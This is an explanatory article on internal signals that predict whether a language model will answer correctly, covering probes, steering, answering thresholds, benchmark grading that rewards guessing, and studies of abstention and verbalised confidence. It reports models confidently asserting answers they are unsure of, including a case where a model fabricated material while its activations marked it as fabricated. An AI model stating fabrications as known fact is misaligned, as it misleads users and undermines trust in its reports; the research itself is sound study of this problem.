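# Expectation of success inside language models, and its effect on abstention, refusal and overconfident answers

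## Answering, abstaining and refusing, and how a model's inner state is read and changed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities learned from a vast body of text. It can produce an answer to almost any factual question, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. But the numbers it computes while producing an answer carry some information about whether the answer will be right. *Expectation of success* means any internal state that predicts whether a model's answer or current approach will succeed. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, raising or lowering such states reportedly changed how confidently models answered and how readily they declined to answer. Some researchers hope to use these states to make models more honest about what they do not know.

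In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three answers were *hallucinations*, meaning false statements of fact presented as if known.

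The model could have responded in other ways. It could have guessed the right date, which would happen about once in 365 blind guesses, and a reader could not have told the guess from knowledge. It could have hedged, either by saying "probably some time in autumn" or by giving a date with a warning that it was unsure. A hedge expresses *verbalised confidence*, which is how sure the model says it is and may differ from the confidence measured from its internal numbers. The model could also have *abstained*, which means declining because it did not know. Or it could have *refused* because a living person's date of birth is private. Refusal here means declining a request that is disallowed or looks disallowed, and refusing a harmless request is an *over-refusal*. Abstentions and refusals can use the same words ("I can't help with that"), so a reader often can't tell them apart from the text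 alone.

### From the question to the first word of the answer

Software first cuts the question into *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words, and this can cause errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which such a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A related model spelled the word out letter by letter and then answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3 failed here because its approach did not work, whereas in the birthday example it lacked a fact.

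The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers*. For each position in the text, each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the position's vector. This running total is the *residual stream*, and its values at a particular layer are among the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

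A model processes the whole question before it produces any of the answer. Researchers looking for signals that predict whether the answer will be correct read the model's inner state between these two steps.

### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest way to look for a property in the activations is to compare two averages. A researcher collects activations from many questions, averages them separately for those the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a *direction*, a fixed vector along which the property varies if the method has worked.

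In a toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose the average activation is (5, 1) for right answers and (2, −3) for wrong answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction scaled to length one is (0.6, 0.8). A new question produces the activation (4, 2). Its *projection*, how far it points along the direction, is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The averages for right and wrong answers project to 3.8 and −1.2. The new question's projection is closer to 3.8, so it looks like one the model will answer correctly.

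A *linear probe* also reduces an activation to one number, but a fitting procedure chooses the weights that best separate two groups of labelled examples. The weighted sum is usually then converted into a probability. Both methods pick up whatever distinguishes the two groups, so if the questions a model gets right happen to be shorter, or more often about geography, the direction may partly track length or geography. A probe therefore has to be tested on new questions, preferably of a different kind from those used to train it.

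AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a signal gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions the model answers correctly, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three it gets wrong. There are nine ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A signal that ordered every pair correctly would score 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

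AUROC measures only *discrimination*, which depends on the order of the scores and not their size. Halving every score in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.89. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right, so if a signal is well calibrated, answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. A signal can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated.

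Probes and projections show that information is present in a model, but not that the model's output depends on it. Researchers test for that dependence by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. In the toy model, adding −3 times the unit direction moves the activation from (4, 2) to (2.2, −0.4) and lowers its projection from 4 to 1, and every later layer then computes from the altered numbers. If a steered model hedges where it used to assert, something along that direction affects how it answers. A large enough change in almost any direction will disturb a model, so a useful experiment also tries random vectors of the same length.

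### When an answer is worth giving

Whether a model ought to answer depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the best *answering threshold*, the level of expected success above which a model should answer and below which it should abstain. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains (*L* = 1), the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% at *L* = 3 and 90% at *L* = 9. At *L* = 0 the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. For example, someone who guesses 365 unknown birthdays can expect 1 right answer and 364 wrong ones, which gives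 a score of 1 point if *L* = 0 and −363 points if *L* = 1.

If the six scores from the AUROC example are treated as probabilities, the rule can be applied to them. With *L* = 0, the model should answer all six questions, which scores 3 points. With *L* = 3, answering all six would score 3 − 9 = −6, but the rule has the model answer only the question at 0.9, which scores 1 point.

A model can thus give too many wrong answers for different reasons, which need different remedies. Its internal signal may fail to separate questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, or the signal may be good but the threshold for answering too low. Subtracting 0.2 from all six scores has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.2. The model answers fewer questions, but the AUROC is unchanged because the scores separate the two kinds of question no better than before.

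### How grading rewards guessing

Developers build a model in two stages, and Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination separately for each. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Any model that produces text can also be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the pretrained model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying an even mix of valid statements and errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has no basis for classifying one that it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

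The bound applies to models with calibrated probabilities, which pretraining tends to produce. It does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. The bound also leaves unexplained why models still guess after the second stage, *post-training*, in which developers turn the text predictor into an assistant and often try to reduce hallucination.

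Post-training uses a few methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on examples of good responses, which can include abstentions. *Preference optimisation* trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be an automatic check against a known answer or a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

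According to Kalai and colleagues, most grading sets *L* to zero, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. They prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore have higher accuracy, and a higher place on a leaderboard, than an otherwise identical model that abstains. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which an admission of ignorance may still score below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

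*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and adds a second source of overconfidence, human preferences. Annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to score such answers higher. Training against that reward model can then favour confident detail over accuracy.

The mathematics is beyond dispute, but the causal claim is less certain. Because benchmark scores are not themselves training rewards, the claim depends on developers tuning their models towards leaderboards, and so towards guessing, which neither work measures directly. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO have reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions. They reproduce one suggestive result from OpenAI, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice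 questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. This would be expected if post-training rewarded something other than accurate probabilities, though it does not identify right-or-wrong grading as the cause.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and stating the penalty for a mistake. For a confidence threshold *t*, the matching penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the rule above solved for *L*. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Several national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence alongside dozens of accuracy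 scores. Developers can also build such penalties into the training reward.

### How often current models answer wrongly or abstain

One widely reported benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, does penalize mistakes. It tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule above with *L* = 1. The company says the score has no penalty for "refusing to answer", by which it means abstention.

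At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The published scores and rates allow a rough estimate of how each model's responses divide. The table's last row is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis listed in spring 2026 with 57% accuracy and a net score of 20. That test used an older set of questions, so the row is only loosely comparable with the others.

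| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partial | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 (older questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gets more than four times as many wrong. Which model ranks higher depends on *L*, the number of points deducted for each wrong answer. Claude leads 68 to 59 on accuracy alone, but with *L* = 3 the same responses would give Gemini about 45 points and Claude about 2. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude, which might have abstained more often if it had been told that each mistake would lose three points.

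Gemini 4 Carbon leaves more than a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. This also bears on the argument about grading, since a leading developer can evidently ship a model that abstains often, whatever accuracy leaderboards reward. Models have made progress since Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, when the leading models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, the leading model scored 54 on a revised version, from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

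The "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis publishes is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined to answer. By the figures in the table, the rate is about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, although the model is wrong on only 22% of questions. A low rate does not mean that a model knows a lot, because a model can reach one by declining nearly everything it does not know. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

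Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. The same revision lowered the figure for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. The models had not changed, so the figures depend heavily on how they are measured and can't be reliably compared with the rates from Artificial Analysis.

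Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more informative about thresholds. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on the public AA-Omniscience questions without web search. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. These roughly cancelled out, and its net score of 0.57 (57 on the scale used above) was slightly below Mythos 5's, within the margin of error. A lower answering threshold would produce this pattern without any gain in knowledge or discrimination, although the published scores don't rule out changes in those too.

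Models sometimes give wrong answers even though their internal state already indicates the problem. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language, and found cases in which the model made something up while its activations represented the material as fabricated. Monitoring had already flagged the Mythos 5.1 transcripts as concerning, and the activations came from an early version of the model, so the finding cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are.

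## Signals that predict a correct answer before it is given

After a model has processed a question such as "Which country is Hungerford in?" but before it starts to answer, its activations may contain information about whether the answer will be right. This information is an *in-advance correctness signal*. Researchers usually look for it by training a probe on the activations at the last token of the question.

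The idea that a model might be able to predict its own success goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly without considering any particular answer. The estimates were reasonable on familiar kinds of task and worse on new ones. Researchers call this chance P(IK), the probability that "I know", and can also measure it by asking a model the same question many times. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measures it as the share of correct answers in 20 attempts at each trivia question, so a model that answers correctly 15 times has a P(IK) of 0.75 for that question.

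### Truth, token probability, difficulty and stated confidence

Four other quantities often rise and fall with the in-advance signal, and experiments can easily mistake one for another.

Many earlier probes tested whether a finished statement was true. If a model has just processed "Hungerford is in France", a good truth probe should give a low score. A signal that predicts whether the model will answer correctly may still be high for the question of where Hungerford is, because the model would have answered "the United Kingdom". Researchers can confuse these two signals in an experiment without noticing. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first cut each of a model's written solutions at the line "FINAL ANSWER" and probed the text before it. A later audit of 1,557 of these solutions found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before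 the cut, so a probe on such text may be checking an answer that is already there.

Next-token probability applies to one particular continuation. A model might split its probability among "England", "Britain" and "the UK", giving each a low probability even though all three are acceptable answers. It might also begin its answer with "The" almost regardless of whether it can answer correctly.

Questions that are easy for people can be hard for a language model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared difficulty for people and for models on about 4,000 competition maths problems, using school students' results and the models' own success rates. One linear probe predicted how hard students found a problem, and another predicted how often the model solved it, both from the same activations,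 taken before the model answered. The rank correlations (1 would mean a perfect ordering) were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success. Even so, the probe for the model's success predicted which problems the model would fail better than the human difficulty scores did.

A model's activations can predict whether it will answer correctly even when its stated confidence does not. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked Llama 3.1 8B how likely it was to answer each trivia question correctly. The stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while a direction in the model's activations reached 0.80. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, stated confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84 for the direction.

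### A direction learned from trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All the questions were open-ended, which made lucky guesses rare. They used the difference of averages described in the previous section, but also subtracted the midpoint between the two averages, so that a score of zero lies halfway between a typical right answer and a typical wrong one. In the toy model, the averages project to 3.8 and −1.2, so the midpoint is 1.3 and the new question, which projects to 4, would score 2.7.

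They used 10,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA to choose the most informative layer in each model. Early layers did poorly, and the signal levelled off around the middle of the model. They then computed the direction from other TriviaQA questions and applied it, unchanged, to five further sets. Three of these tested knowledge: the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, and the winners of Olympic gold medals. The other two were simple sums ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems told as short stories. The AUROC figures were:

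| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
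| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The most useful comparison is with an "assessor", a classifier that works from the text of the question, without access to the answering model's activations. On TriviaQA, the assessor beat the direction for five of the six models. On the three other knowledge sets and the simple sums, the direction did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The direction picks up something more general than the assessor, which had presumably learned which sorts of trivia questions each model tends to get wrong, and this helped little with birth years or sums.

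However, the direction learned from trivia scores close to chance on GSM8K, and choosing the best layer for each model with hindsight raises the scores to 0.68 at most. The trouble lies with problems that take several steps. Results for simple sums are among the best in the table, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the failure as one on arithmetic. The models also got only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems right, which suggests that they were answering without writing out much working. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes directly on maths and reached AUROCs of up to 0.85, so maths problems do produce a signal, but the direction learned from trivia doesn't capture it.

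Directions learned from the narrower question sets were mostly at right angles to one another, so some probably reflect cues specific to one set. TriviaQA covers many subjects, which may be why its direction transferred best. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that the signal was strongest in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. It had the highest scores on TriviaQA and Medals, but came fifth out of six on birth years. Only one model of that size was tested, so this is weak evidence that the signal strengthens with model size.

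Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. The questions that drew this response scored lower along the direction than questions the models tried to answer but got wrong. The grading counted "I don't know" as wrong, which would tend to lower these questions' scores anyway, but that doesn't explain why they scored lower than the other questions marked wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also works as a measure of confidence. But this is a correlation, and they did not steer the models to test whether the direction causes abstention.

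### Predicting whether code will work

Code is convenient for this kind of study because automatic tests can grade it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 444 programming tasks. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of them. A linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, predicted which attempts would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881.

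Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore removed the influence of length by fitting a straight line between prompt length and each of the activation's 2,560 numbers, then subtracting the line's prediction from that number. A probe trained on the remaining values still reached an AUC of 0.842.

Length therefore explains little of the result. Other features of the prompt could explain much more, since the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used problems from the same source, LiveCodeBench, and compared their probes with a simple model based on which words appear in the prompt. For a small Qwen coding model, the probe scored 0.91 and the word model 0.86. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the word model scored slightly higher than the probe, at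 0.83 against 0.81.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report that a small fraction of the numbers in an activation, which they call neurons, carries most of the information about whether the model will answer correctly. A probe on the whole activation does not show this. *Value neurons* are those that best predict the value of the current state, which is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from there. *Dopamine neurons* are those that best predict how much a step of reasoning has changed that probability. The names come from an analogy with animal brains, where dopamine neurons respond when a reward is better or worse than expected.

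The change is known as the *temporal-difference error*. If *V*(*s*ₜ) is the value after step *t*, the error for that step is

δₜ = γ*V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋₁),

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 there is no discount, and the error is simply the new value minus the old one. At the end, the value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in three steps:

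| Point in the solution | Value | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0.4 | |
| After step 1, a useful substitution | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| After step 2, a slip in the arithmetic | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| After step 3, a wrong final answer | 0 | −0.2 |

The wrong answer produces only a small error, because after the slip the model was already likely to fail. The three errors add up to −0.4, which is the whole fall from the initial value to zero. Xu and colleagues measured values in a real model by letting it finish the solution several times from the same point and counting the successes. They trained the dopamine probe only on steps with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction, so it would have learned from steps 1 and 2 here but not from step 3.

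Researchers identified value neurons by training a small neural network as a probe to predict success, then discarding the inputs to which it gave the least weight. The probe predicted success about as well with under 1% of the inputs as with all of them. Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its accuracy on a maths benchmark from 75% to 20%, averaged over the four layers tested. Removing random neurons made almost no difference. On two tests of factual recall, removing value neurons changed accuracy by less than four points.

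This shows that the model's reasoning depends on those neurons, but not that they represent its chance of success. A few positions in a model's activations often have unusually large values, and deleting them could do a lot of damage whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons may overlap with these positions and call the evidence preliminary.

Value neurons predicted correctness before the answer slightly better on average than the alternatives. Across four models and two benchmarks, their average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length, 0.60 for a linear probe on the full activation, 0.52 for verbalised confidence and 0.48 for token probability. On the smallest model, question length beat value neurons on both benchmarks. The dopamine probe had a more practical use, which was choosing among four candidates that a model wrote for each next step. Average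 accuracy on the maths benchmark was 72% when the probe chose, compared with 66% when the choice was random. Such scores track how well a whole approach is going, which is the subject of the next section.

### Forecasts made partway through the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can probe the activations at any point along the way. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing Before Saying*, using two models and three sets of maths problems, balanced so that a random prediction of success or failure would be right half the time. Before the model wrote any reasoning, their probe predicted with 60% to 76% accuracy whether its answer would be correct. BERT, a small language model that used only the text, was 2 to 7 points less accurate.

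The probe did not always become more accurate after the model had reasoned. For Llama 3.1 8B on olympiad problems, it was right 76% of the time both before the reasoning began and after it finished. On a set of algebra questions, its accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. When a probe does no better after the model has worked through the whole problem, its predictions may depend mainly on the type of problem.

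Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that write much longer reasoning and often reach several intermediate answers. They split the text at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and probed the activation at the end of each piece, just after an intermediate answer. Most of their results are therefore about checking answers already written. In one experiment, they also probed earlier points within each piece and found some information about whether the coming answer would be correct. The probe's accuracy was 79% at the end, about 10 points lower at the halfway mark and 14 points lower a tenth of the way in.

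These probes were well calibrated on the kind of problem used to train them, with average errors mostly below 0.1, but were much less reliable on other kinds. For one model, a probe trained on GSM8K was off by 0.25 on average when applied to harder competition problems, so a predicted 90% chance of success could not be relied on.

Longer reasoning also makes success harder to predict from the question alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. From low to high effort, its accuracy on maths rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC of a linear probe on the pre-answer activations fell from 0.78 to 0.64. At high effort, a more flexible probe reached 0.76. The outcome may depend more on steps the model has yet to take, but the flexible probe's result suggests that some of the information is still present and is only harder for a linear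 probe to extract.

Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through its 48 layers four times. Many solutions contained the answer before the final line, so he ran a stricter test on logic puzzles, using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluding any solution that had already stated an answer. A probe on the activations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability. A language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the visible text did about as well, at 0.770, so the text also contained the information. Similar probes worked on an ordinary model too, though less well, so the loops are not essential.

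### How a model arrives at the confidence it states

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that verbalised confidence is not the in-advance signal put into words. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in each answer. They looked at three positions in the text: the last token before the answer, the line break just after the answer, and the colon after which the model writes its rating.

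Steering at the line break, along the direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases, raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also changed the rating, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating. At the line break, the model has not yet processed the request for a rating, so it apparently assesses each answer whether or not a prompt asks it to, and retrieves that assessment when one does.

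Two further experiments support this account. Kumaran and colleagues took the activation at the line break from a question the model was unsure about and inserted it at the same place in a question it was sure about. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. In the second experiment, they blocked the colon position from drawing on particular earlier parts of the text. Blocking the question and answer had no more effect than blocking an unrelated position, but with a short prompt, blocking the line break changed about a fifth of the ratings.

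The stored assessment reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Token probability still predicted whether the answer was right slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

Verbalised confidence seems to depend mostly on an evaluation the model makes after it has produced an answer. This helps explain why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got such poor results when they asked models for a confidence percentage before they answered, since the models had no answer yet to evaluate. It also means that changing the signal present before an answer need not change the confidence a model states afterwards.

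### Self-assessment or a familiar question?

The main objection to all these probes is that they may detect hard questions or unfamiliar topics rather than self-assessment. A teacher can often predict that a pupil will fail a hard exam question without knowing anything about that pupil. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on birth years, the correct answers with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A. A. Milne, author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored high, but the model put his birth ten years too late. A direction that tracked fame would produce the same pattern.

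How much this matters depends on what the signal is for. Expectation of success, as defined at the start, only has to predict success, and difficulty does predict it. A signal that tracks difficulty may therefore be enough for a developer who wants a model to abstain more sensibly. Testing the stronger claim, that a model has information about its own knowledge that an outsider lacks, requires holding difficulty constant.

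One such test uses one model's activations to predict another's errors. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model, for example Llama 3.1 8B, would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of Gemma or Qwen on the same question. Overall, Llama's own activations predicted its success no better than the other models' did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a signal that predicted Gemma's success would usually predict Llama's too.

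They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On the factual questions in this set, a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's did, in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts. On maths questions, there was no advantage at any layer.

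This is the best evidence that the signal is partly about the model itself, but the effect is small. The advantage was only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. On the TriviaQA questions where models disagreed, the published differences imply an AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for the model's own probe. Most of the probes' predictive power on factual questions must therefore come from information that other models share. Ashuach and colleagues also found that questions reduced to their names and nouns kept much of their predictive power, which suggests that the signal reflects familiarity with the topic.

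Another test compares two attempts by the same model at the same question, one right and one wrong. It works only for signals taken after the reasoning has begun, because before any output the activations are identical for both attempts. In a second set of logic puzzles, Kirin found that token probability combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps needed, predicted success about as well as the activations did (0.681 against 0.683). Yet within pairs of attempts at the same puzzle, the probe gave the correct one a higher score 74% of the time. The probe seems to have detected attempts that were rushing to a wrong answer, and a simple classifier based on the words did equally well. On GSM8K and a related model, the results were too uncertain to show any effect.

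*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) holds difficulty fixed in another way, by pairing each problem with a copy that contains a planted mistake. This is a good control, but it tests whether a model detects an error already in the text, which makes it closer to a truth probe than to a forecast. Simple baselines also matter, because in one evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse than a rule based on length in all 20 runs.

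A more decisive test of the question-only signal would change what a model knows while keeping the questions the same. Researchers could choose two groups of obscure people, matched so that questions about them are equally hard for other models, and train a model on texts about all of them that give birth dates for only one group. They could then ask the model when each person was born. The signal should rise for both groups if it tracks familiarity, but mainly for the group with birth dates in the texts if it tracks whether the model can answer.

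## The value axis: expecting a course of action to succeed

Suppose a model has to find the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰ and starts multiplying: 49, 343, 2,401. Every line is correct, but the plan is poor because the model will probably make a mistake long before it reaches the hundredth power. A better plan is to notice that the last digits repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, which makes the answer 1. An in-advance correctness signal depends only on the question, so it is the same whichever plan the model later adopts, and detecting that a plan is going badly requires a signal that changes as the model works.

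Reinforcement learning has an exact definition of how promising a situation is. The *value* of a state *s* is the total reward that an agent can expect from that point on,

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …],

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, γ is the discount, and E means the average over everything that might happen if the agent goes on behaving as it normally does. Without a discount, and with a single reward of 1 point for success at the end, this is the chance of success, as in the previous section. Success means whatever earns the reward. That might be a correct answer, but it might also be a program that runs or a paragraph that pleases a reader, so a plan can have a high value where no question of fact arises.

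In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether a model tracks something like value while it writes. They define value as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals, which is slightly narrower than *V*(*s*). Suppose the current strategy has a 10% chance of working, but there is an 80% chance that the model will switch to one that works 70% of the time. The value of the state is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58, compared with 0.1 for the current strategy. A model that is about to backtrack may therefore be likely to succeed even though its current strategy is likely to fail. The experiments do not separate these two quantities.

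### A direction from guessing games

To find a direction for value, Jiang and colleagues needed text in which the chance of success changes at a known point. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations, each a game with a hidden criterion such as "include a dash" or "mention a gemstone". The player receives a paragraph, rewrites it, and gets +1 if the new version meets the criterion and −1 if not. After five failures, the game moves to the next paragraph. Claude wrote the player's part in the style of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The player guesses wrong at first, discovers the criterion at a randomly chosen paragraph between the second and the sixth, and meets it on the first attempt from then on.

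Jiang and colleagues then ran these conversations through the real Qwen3-8B and recorded its activations on the first paragraph after the discovery. In one game the criterion is a dash and the paragraph reads "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." They averaged the activations over the words after the dash and subtracted the average over the words before it. The *value axis* is the mean of these differences over all *N* games,

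*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ is the average activation after the decisive word or mark in game *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the average before it.

In a simplified example with two games, each activation has two numbers. In the first game, the average activation is (1, 2) before the dash and (6, 4) after it, a difference of (5, 2). In the second, the averages are (2, 0) and (5, 4), a difference of (3, 4). The axis is the mean of the two differences, (4, 3). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6).

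To take a reading from a piece of text with *n* tokens, Jiang and colleagues average the cosine between each token's activation *h*ₜ and the axis:

val = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*h*ₜ, *v*), where cos(*h*, *v*) = *h*·*v* / (|*h*| |*v*|).

The cosine is the projection from the first section divided by the activation's length, so it runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the activation's direction. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (3, 4) and (4, −3), each of length 5. Their projections are 4.8 and 1.4, so their cosines are 0.96 and 0.28, and the reading is the average of the cosines, 0.62. From here on, "projection on the value axis" means the cosine.

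For steering by a multiple α of the unit-length axis, the formula is

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*/|*v*|.

Jiang and colleagues give the strength as a percentage of the average length of an activation. In the toy model that length is 5, so a strength of −50% means α = −2.5. This moves (3, 4) to (1, 2.5) and lowers its cosine from 0.96 to about 0.85.

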